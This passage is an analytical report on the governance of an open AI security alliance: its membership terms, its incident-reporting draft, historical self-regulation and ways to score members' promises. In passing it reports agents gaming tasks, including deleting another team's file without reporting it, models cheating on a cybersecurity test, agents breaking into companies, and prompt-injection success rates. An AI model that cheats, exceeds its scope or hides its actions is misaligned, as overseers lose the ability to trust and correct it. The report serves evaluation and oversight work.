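A coalition can require independent tests before a release, or incident reports within four business days, only if its members have agreed to such rules. Members normally agree by signing a contract that refers to a charter. These documents set out who may join, what members must do, who pays, who makes decisions, who may read confidential material, and what the coalition can do to a member that breaks the rules.

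The Open Secure AI Alliance enrols members through the Linux Foundation's online system. In early September 2026, the alliance's website listed no charter, fees, voting rules or penalties. Applicants presumably see some terms when they enrol, so there may be rules that outsiders can't read. The AI Alliance publishes much more about how it runs itself.

| Question | Open Secure AI Alliance | AI Alliance |
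|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Companies, researchers and government bodies, after vetting | Organisations that sponsor a major part of the programme; individuals can contribute without joining |
| What does joining oblige? | No duties listed | Projects must disclose their leaders, funding and sources of data, and use open licences |
| Who pays? | No fees listed | Members of its industry association pay dues in four tiers |
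| Who decides? | The Linux Foundation hosts it; no board or voting rules listed | Two boards, with committees under them |
| Who sees confidential information? | The SAFE draft promises confidentiality and neutral operation | Nobody; members should not bring any |
| What follows a breach? | No penalties listed | A remedy that the board approves; the AI Alliance can also end its support |

The SAFE draft would introduce the first substantial duties, but it has its own list of proposed members. Virtualization Review reports that the list includes independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and government and standards organisations, as well as companies that make or use AI. A company could therefore apparently belong to the alliance without ever taking on SAFE's duties. The alliance could prevent this by making SAFE a condition of membership, though it would probably lose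 some members.

### What a long membership list proves

Tech.eu reports that when NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford was asked in Prague in October 2026 whether the alliance was merely symbolic, he pointed to the number of participants. When asked why OpenAI wasn't a member, he said the Linux Foundation was still vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds of companies".

The alliance's rapid growth and the queue to join it are weak evidence of safety work, because joining seems to require little of members. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which explains why the company joined, mentions the chance to share existing work and learn from others, but doesn't mention any duty that GitLab has accepted.

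Suppose 100 companies would contribute engineers to an alliance and 400 mainly want to be listed as members. If joining has no requirements, all 500 join, and only one member in five contributes. Suppose instead that each member must lend the alliance an engineer for three months a year. If 90 of the willing companies and 10 of the others accept, the alliance has only 100 members, but nine in ten of them contribute.

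The Linux Foundation already runs a roughly similar body, Akrites, to repair critical open-source software. Its founding members commit engineers, security expertise and money, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Demanding membership requirements would keep out universities and small clinics, but a coalition can let them help without joining. OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) opens technical work to everyone, members or not, while a governing board guides the organisation.

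It isn't clear what the vetting covers. Weatherford said only that there are some companies and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this". If the Linux Foundation only confirms who an applicant is, outsiders can't learn anything about the applicant's safety record from its approval. The foundation's membership agreement for another of its bodies makes signing "an irrevocable, binding obligation" to pay a fee based on the number of employees. A similar clause could oblige members to provide engineers' time or incident reports.

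### Who is missing

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not on the alliance's list in October. The queue probably doesn't explain the absence of at least three of them. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the backers of Akrites, so the Linux Foundation already works with them. The Stack reports that Anthropic stayed out because of Amodei's concerns about open-weight models. Google's and OpenAI's reasons are harder to guess, since both have published open-weight models and signed the letter supporting them.

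The SAFE draft would treat open and proprietary systems alike, but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other companies in summer 2026, have not agreed to report anything to SAFE. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, who wants the major developers "at the table" and agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope.

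The apparent absence of Chinese developers may be a bigger gap for joint work on open-weight models. Neither Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* nor Tech.eu's October report names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai as a member. Both articles list only some of the members, though, so this doesn't prove that the four are absent.

Chinese companies take part in other Linux Foundation projects. The foundation's September announcement describes Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Huawei working together on open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. But Tech.eu's transcript of Weatherford's remark about unwanted participants includes "some counties", presumably a mishearing of "countries", so nationality may be a factor in the vetting.

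Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If none of those companies belongs to the alliance, its members built at most one of the eight.

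This is a count of models, not a share of use. OpenRouter's figures also leave out models that people run on their own machines or access directly through the developer. Nobody appears to have published a sound figure for alliance members' share of all open-model use.

Any such figure would depend on which members it counted, because Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face also distribute models that other companies trained. Suppose members trained the models behind 10% of open-model use but hosted 60% of it. A release threshold for developers would affect the models behind that 10%, while a safety classifier that hosts turn on by default could protect users in the 60%.

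Hosts could also decline to list a powerful model until an independent team had tested it, which would put pressure on developers outside the coalition. A determined attacker could still get the weights elsewhere. The hosts would need legal advice before agreeing on such a policy, because competitors who jointly refuse to carry a product may be organising an illegal boycott.

### NVIDIA's several roles

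According to Techzine, NVIDIA handed over the alliance so that no single vendor would steer it. The Linux Foundation now runs the website and admits members, but NVIDIA still has much of the engineering, including the NOOA framework and the OpenShell sandbox.

NVIDIA also sells the chips that many open-weight models run on, develops the Nemotron models and is buying Hugging Face, where other developers publish their models. Open Source For You's *Nvidia Hands Over the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation* links the purchase to the handover and argues that a separate home helps the alliance keep its open identity.

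These roles could conflict in a single investigation. Suppose an agent built on Nemotron, downloaded from Hugging Face and running inside OpenShell, leaks a hospital's records. Investigators would have to work out whether the model, the sandbox or the hospital's settings caused the leak. NVIDIA's engineers would know the most about the model and the sandbox, but the company would have a strong interest in blaming the settings. NVIDIA should supply evidence but have no vote on the finding.

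The purchase could also affect the balance of votes. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), SAFE's five lead drafters include NVIDIA, Hugging Face and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat. If each member had one vote, IBM would already control two, and NVIDIA would too once it owned Hugging Face. A charter can avoid this by giving each corporate group a single vote.

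A coalition needs members that gain enough from the work to pay for it, so excluding NVIDIA from every decision would go too far. A more practical approach would be to limit any one company's board seats and apply the AI Alliance's rule that each project must disclose where its code, data and funding came from.

Fees can create a similar problem. In the AI Alliance's industry association, platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee and gold members get a vote for the committee. The association states openly that dues pay for policy work and advocacy, so this is reasonable for a lobby group. If SAFE sold seats this way, companies could buy influence over findings about their own products.

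The Linux Foundation is neutral between vendors, with no obvious reason to favour Cisco over Microsoft, but it has taken a side on openness. On the day the alliance launched, the Foundation called open models and weights "foundational to secure AI". A harder test of its neutrality would be a report suggesting that an attack had succeeded only because a developer had published a model's weights.

According to the Linux Foundation, the SAFE draft recommends independent governance so that no single vendor or "industry segment" controls the findings. Companies that favour open models are one such segment. Governance seats for hospitals, independent researchers and closed-model developers would help, as would a rule keeping SAFE's analysts out of the alliance's policy work. The drafters need to spell out that separation because, according to SiliconANGLE, the alliance itself would analyse the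 reports.

### Who may read a confidential report

The AI Alliance tells members never to bring confidential information into its projects, discussions or events. This suits a body that publishes everything, and it also helps members comply with competition law. SAFE depends on confidential reports, so it can't adopt the same rule.

Showing every report to every member would be almost as risky as publishing it. If each of 120 members had a 0.5% chance of leaking a given report, the chance that at least one would leak it would be about 45%. Even without a leak, a member that sells chips might learn from a report that one of its customers was trying a rival's hardware.

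The proposed membership also includes government bodies. Companies, like pilots, are unlikely to report a near miss voluntarily if their regulator can read the report. SAFE could let a small staff at the neutral host read the original, give affected organisations and suppliers the parts they need, and send everyone else an anonymised summary of the lessons. The system could notify the company that filed the report each time someone else opened the original.

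### When a member breaks its word

SAFE's emphasis on learning rather than enforcement is sensible for honest accidents. But a member that hides a break-in for six months has broken its promise to the others, and SAFE could penalise it for the concealment without penalising it for the break-in.

The AI Alliance's rules for breaches concern how members run projects. If a member violates the requirements for a project the Alliance supports, the Alliance may "rally the community and its resources to provide a remedy". These requirements mainly protect openness, so a member could follow them all and still publish an unsafe model.

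A penalty deters members only if they expect someone to notice a breach. Suppose testing a retrained copy of a model costs $200,000, and a company caught skipping the test loses $1 million in business. If the coalition catches one breach in ten, the expected loss from skipping is $100,000, so skipping the test is cheaper. If it catches three in ten, the expected loss rises to $300,000, and running the test is cheaper.

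Expulsion is not a very credible threat against the largest members. If the alliance expelled NVIDIA, it would lose the company behind several of its main tools. Smaller penalties are more credible. A coalition could announce that a member missed a deadline, suspend its vote or stop it from using the coalition's name in advertising. The coalition should still send the member urgent warnings, since withholding them would endanger the member's customers.

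An independent panel should impose the penalties, because the other members may compete with the accused member and benefit from its embarrassment. Written reasons and a right of appeal would also make a suspension harder to mistake for a boycott.

### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association made participation a condition of membership, and members accepted written codes on pollution, transport and emergency planning. For years the association did not require outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

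*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied more than 3,000 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. American law makes such facilities report their toxic releases, so the study could compare members with non-members. It estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally release, weighted by toxicity, and tracked how each company's facilities compared with that estimate. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly.

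Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in other ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average in the years before the programme required outside certification. Membership may have reduced the pressure on companies to do more, but the estimate doesn't show why participation had this effect.

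These findings are most relevant to promises that cost a member money and that outsiders can't easily check, such as reporting near misses. They are much less relevant to Model Risk Bench, which helps anyone who downloads it, whether or not other members keep their promises. Responsible Care's members had at least accepted written codes, while the Open Secure AI Alliance has published no such codes. The studies were possible only because non-members had to report their pollution too. No comparable figures exist for AI incidents, so a similar failure in an AI coalition could go unnoticed for years.

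The American nuclear industry chose stricter rules. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every operator joined. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each site and grade it from 1 to 5. The institute shares the grades with the operators' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

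Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with much of the improvement in nuclear safety that followed. His book is a case study, and he had no non-members for comparison because every operator had joined. Tighter government regulation after Three Mile Island could explain part of the improvement.

The institute's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how much it relied on the regulator. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

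An AI coalition could copy the inspections, the grades and the meetings of chief executives, but it would probably have less influence over its members. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies that lost little by sharing their methods, while the alliance's members compete with each other. And nobody can recall an open-weight model the way a regulator can close a reactor. Customers and insurers could apply some of the missing pressure. A bank could refuse to buy agent software from a member that wouldn't show it the latest inspection grade, and an insurer could charge that member more.

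## Judging whether the promises are kept

A bank that wants to avoid a coalition's careless members first has to find out which members kept their promises. This is difficult with the Open Secure AI Alliance because most of its promises have no deadline and no named company responsible for carrying them out. An evaluator has to work out who should do what, and by when, before looking for evidence.

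### Turning a promise into something to check

The evaluator first copies out every sentence about what the coalition or its members will do. For each one, she writes down who must act, what they must do, by when, what would prove they did it, and what happens if they don't. If the documents don't answer one of these questions, she leaves the answer blank. The table does this for two of the alliance's promises.

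| | Launch promise on vulnerabilities | First report under the SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The alliance; no company in particular | The member whose AI system caused the event |
| What | Fix and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies | Send a confidential report |
| By when | No date | Four business days |
| Proof | None described | The report, which outsiders can't see |
| Consequence of failure | None described | SAFE favours learning over enforcement |

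The launch promise is almost impossible to break, since one repair in ten years would satisfy it. The SAFE deadline isn't in force yet, but once it is, a member that takes nine business days will clearly have broken it.

Promises also differ in how close they come to preventing harm. Mistral released the safety classifier Shieldstral in August 2026 with the aim of giving defenders tools they control. The output is the classifier, which anyone can download to confirm that it exists. To show adoption, members would have to name the services on which they run it. To show reduced harm, somebody would have to compare how often those services gave dangerous help before and after they adopted it. Download counts don't prove adoption, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times a month, while another company may copy it once and use it for a million customers.

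The evaluator can then give each promise one of four marks:

- Delivered: outsiders can obtain or inspect what the coalition promised.
- Draft: the coalition has published a proposal that isn't yet in force.
- Unverified: members may be keeping the promise, but outsiders can't tell.
- Absent: neither the promised thing nor a proposal for it is public.

Two people should mark the promises separately, compare their reasons and record the date of the evidence. They shouldn't average the marks. A coalition that delivered nine promised tools but never opened its promised incident exchange would score 90%, although the exchange might have prevented more harm than all nine tools.

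The last step is to ask what would have happened without the coalition. This is easy for Safetensors, which existed before the alliance did. It is easier to wrongly credit the alliance with company safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Seven of them, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, now belong to the alliance, but they wrote their policies at least seven months before it launched. There would be better evidence of the alliance's influence if several members began testing retrained copies of their models after joining, while similar companies outside it did not.

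### Sixteen companies and the White House

The fullest attempt to score promises of this kind is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It checked what sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024 to keep an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments. The companies had made these to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as outside testing, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights.

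They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. For example, a general commitment to research on social risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company got a point if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because just over half of the final scores awarded a point, and two people guessing at random in those proportions would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for example, what "advancing privacy" requires.

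The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, did worst with 13%. The eight companies that later joined the Open Secure AI Alliance averaged slightly over 50%. Microsoft had the highest score of the eight, 73%, and NVIDIA scored exactly 50%.

Companies did worst on protecting unreleased weights, where eleven of the sixteen, including NVIDIA, IBM and Meta, scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports. The result matters for open-weight developers too, because someone could steal a model before its developer finishes testing whether it is safe to publish.

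Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got full marks. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum just for belonging to a consortium run by a US government institute. Anyone scoring a coalition should avoid counting membership this way, since every member would earn the point automatically.

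The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places in the study and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, but this does not show that membership raised their scores. One of the points depended largely on Forum membership itself, though a single point accounts for only 3.3 of the 33.7 percentage points between the groups. A more serious problem is that the Forum admits companies that develop the most advanced models, and these probably had more safety staff and published more documents before they joined. Without scores from before the Forum existed, nobody can separate the Forum's effect from these earlier differences.

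### Nine developers graded by experts

Yes-or-no questions can't distinguish a thorough safety test from a token one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. Seven outside researchers and governance experts then graded nine developers in six areas. They used absolute standards and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

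| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety framework | Named as an alliance member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | No |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | No |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | No |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
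| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Yes |

Both alliance members, xAI and Mistral, failed. The institute stopped collecting evidence almost eight weeks before the alliance launched, so the grades can't be blamed on the alliance, but they are a useful baseline. If the two companies still have no adequate safety frameworks in two years, membership will have done little to help them develop one.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a developer publishes the standing instructions it gives its own chatbot, which matters less when customers download the model and write their own instructions. But an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy as easily as a closed one, and Mistral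 had promised a safety framework in Seoul. Mistral also didn't answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about it.

These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic came first even though the experts criticised it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause. A company that promised nothing and did nothing would get an F without breaking a promise. An evaluator of a coalition needs both kinds of score, because members judged only on whether they keep their promises can do well by promising very little.

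The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven gave Anthropic about a C+ or whether some gave it an A and others an F. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests that one way to combine expert opinions is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read each other's reasons and then grade again. A coalition could publish the range of grades from each round without naming the experts.

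### What public documents miss

When Wang and colleagues gave a company a score of zero, the company might have done nothing, done the work without publicizing it, or described it on a web page that it later removed. A score of one could also be wrong, because a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. The Future of Life Institute also used press reports and survey answers, but acknowledges that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful.

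Developers can reasonably withhold some details, because explaining exactly how they guard their weights would help thieves. But for each of the three indicators for weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point. No company earned all three, so most could presumably disclose more than they do.

Dates are particularly hard to check from documents. If a member promises to test each model before release but publishes the test report a month afterwards, the report doesn't prove that the test came first. The member could prove it by publishing a digital fingerprint of the finished report, like those used to sign model files, on the day of the release. A report written or altered later wouldn't match the fingerprint. This takes almost no effort and keeps the contents private until the member is ready to publish them, although it can't show that the test was any good.

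### Testing the models instead

Outsiders can test a company's models instead of relying on its documents. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis mainly tests models on harmful requests. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, also tests what agents do while they work. It has 17 benchmarks and, according to Gray Swan, reports on 78 models.

Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using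 and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model or group | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

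The open-weight models did badly, but the two worst results came from closed models. Small differences in the table may mean nothing. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, almost the same as Opus 5.5. The error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Low scores on this test also don't guarantee good behaviour on another. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to break the rules of a cybersecurity test. These two companies did best in Gray Swan's ranking, although the British tests included an older model, GPT-5.4.

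On the prompt-injection test, hidden instructions succeeded within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

A company that expects only an occasional attack would like to know the risk from each one. If every attack has the same chance *p* of working and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 works is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵. This formula can be solved for *p*:

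- Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: *p* = 1 − (1 − 0.943)^(1/15), or about 17%.
- Gemini 4 Argon: *p* = 1 − (1 − 0.023)^(1/15), or about 0.16%.

Under this assumption, a single attack is roughly 110 times as likely to work against the NVIDIA model, although the published rates differ by a factor of only 41.

Independence is doubtful, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on an earlier Gray Swan test that recorded whether prompt injections succeeded after different numbers of attempts.

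| Attempts | Measured success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If a model has resisted 90 tricks in one situation, ten more probably won't change much. Someone who knew only the result after 100 attempts and assumed the attempts were independent would estimate that a single attack succeeds 1% of the time, when the actual rate is almost five times that.

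The comparison between the NVIDIA and Google models holds despite this problem. Even without assuming that the attacks are independent, the average success rate per attack must be between one-fifteenth of the published figure, if no two attacks ever work in the same case, and the full figure, if all 15 work in the same cases. That range is 6.3% to 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 0.15% to 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. The ranges don't overlap, so Google's model is more resistant on this test.

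Gray Swan also ran a public competition in November to break 24 models. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was again the easiest to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. The attacks were different, so this figure can't replace the 17%, but it makes the earlier poor result less likely to be an accident of one test.

### Who pays the tester

Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It lets anyone reuse the results. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with companies it ranks.

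Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. These 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias, and form part of Model Risk Bench. NVIDIA's poor result on prompt injection suggests that Gray Swan is willing to publish a partner's bad results. But Gray Swan lists that test separately from the 12, so the result is weak evidence about whether NVIDIA's involvement affected them. Readers could check by ranking the models separately on the 12 joint benchmarks and the other five. If NVIDIA's models did much better on the joint ones, the choice of tests would need explaining.

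On 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of the NVIDIA model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that Gray Swan helped make this version. If so, it was testing its own work, and another organisation should repeat such a test before a customer relies on the result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, describes a second independent ranking of how well models' safeguards hold up, which could be used to check some of Gray Swan's other results.

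### Why these scores don't measure a coalition's effect

These tests don't show that the alliance makes models worse, even though its members NVIDIA and SpaceXAI did badly on them and two non-members, OpenAI and Anthropic, did well on reward hacking. The companies differed long before the alliance existed, and it was only four months old when Gray Swan launched the tracker. Many members, such as Visa and CrowdStrike, are there mainly to use or protect AI, so a ranking of developers is little help in judging what they have done.

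To estimate the alliance's effect, an evaluator needs to measure both members and similar companies outside the alliance at least twice. Suppose members' open-weight models follow hidden instructions 60% of the time now and 40% a year later, while comparable models from other developers go from 58% to 45%. Members improved by 20 percentage points and the others by 13, so about 7 points might be due to membership.

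Even that estimate could be too low or too high. Developers outside the alliance can download Model Risk Bench, so the alliance may have caused part of their 13-point improvement too. Developers that already planned to improve may also have been more likely to join. The evaluator can reduce this second problem by comparing companies that were improving at the same rate beforehand. She also has to use the same version of the test with the same number of attacks, or the change in scores may come from the test.

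### Assessors inside the laboratory

Model tests can't show whether a company ignored a warning before release or kept an incident quiet. Checking that requires seeing the company's records, and outside testers have usually had much less access. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some had days instead of weeks to examine a model. Researchers often shared one connection to the model, with a usage limit.

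OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has let outsiders examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it went further and signed agreements with four assessors, whose roles ITPro describes.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judges whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
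| METR | Makes separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training |
| Goodfire | Analyses models during training to help find and correct faults |

Depending on the job, assessors can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers. This lets them check claims that outsiders have to take on trust. For example, if OpenAI says a monitor catches agents that exceed their authority, an assessor with access to the monitoring records can look for cases it missed.

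The four differ in how independent they are of OpenAI. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to their models.

SecureBio, which also assesses AI models, has published rules that would suit any such arrangement. It discloses its funding and keeps control of its methods and conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. At OpenAI, it would also be useful to have a rule setting out what the company must do if an assessor finds a serious fault and managers disagree.

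OpenAI had signed the White House Accord and was also under pressure from California, which had just sued it, alleging 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the deadline covers NVIDIA and SpaceXAI, which also signed the accord, at least two alliance members will soon have auditors whose findings an evaluator can ask to see.

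Outsiders can test an open-weight model for as long as they like, but having the weights doesn't let them see the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, the results of earlier tests or the logs of a member's agents. If an open coalition wants outsiders to believe its claims about these records, it needs assessors with inside access as much as OpenAI does.

The alliance has more than 120 members, too many to inspect closely. If an assessor visited 12 members at random each year, each would have about a 10% chance of a visit. In the earlier penalty example, a 10% chance of getting caught was too low to make an honest test worthwhile. If only 20 members train powerful models or run large numbers of agents, limiting the 12 visits to those members would raise each one's chance to 60%.

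### A scorecard for December 2026

The scorecard uses evidence available on 4 December 2026, except for the entries on SAFE and members' rules, which are based on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website as it stood on 2 September. The promises come from that website and NVIDIA's launch announcement.

| Promise | Kind of evidence needed | What is public | Mark | Likely without the alliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
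| Provide a framework that makes agents easier to trace | Output | NOOA, available since July | Delivered | Probably; a version existed before the launch |
| Provide a safe format for weights | Output | Safetensors | Delivered | Yes; it was already in use |
| Evaluate models rigorously | Output | Model Risk Bench, released on 1 December | Delivered, as a set of tests | Perhaps, with fewer contributors |
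| Test systems together and share evidence | Adoption | Jointly written tests, but no record of which members run them | Unverified | Partly |
| Find, fix and disclose vulnerabilities | Adoption | Several scanners, but no joint count of repairs | Unverified | Partly; Akrites does similar work |
| Turn discoveries into protections for everyone | Adoption | Public tools, but no record linking them to members' discoveries | Unverified | Partly |
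| Collect incidents and near misses confidentially | Output, then adoption | A proposal open for comment | Draft | Probably not on this scale |
| Tell affected parties promptly | Adoption | Part of the same proposal | Draft | Partly; some laws already require notice |
| Set clear rules against malicious misuse | Output | No rules for members on the website | Absent | Members can set their own terms |
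| Give defenders everywhere tools they can trust and control | Reduced harm | Tools, but no figures on harm prevented | Unverified | Unknown |

The "absent" mark is the most open to dispute. NVIDIA calls for clear rules against misuse but doesn't say who should write them, and it may have meant governments. The alliance may also have published rules after 2 September. SpaceXAI's plan to publish the Grok weights isn't on the scorecard because it would make models more open, not safer. Grok 4.7 was still closed in December, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

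The alliance never promised to test retrained copies of a model before release or to withhold a dangerous one, so it can't lose marks on the scorecard for failing to do either. It could still earn "delivered" on every line even if a member published a model that helps people build weapons.

A good date for the next scorecard is 27 July 2027, a year after the launch. By then the alliance could publish how many members ran Model Risk Bench before their latest release, how many vulnerabilities they fixed together and, if SAFE has opened, how many incident reports arrived on time. If SAFE is still a request for comments, the evaluator should change SAFE's mark from "draft" to "absent", because after a year it would still not be protecting anyone.
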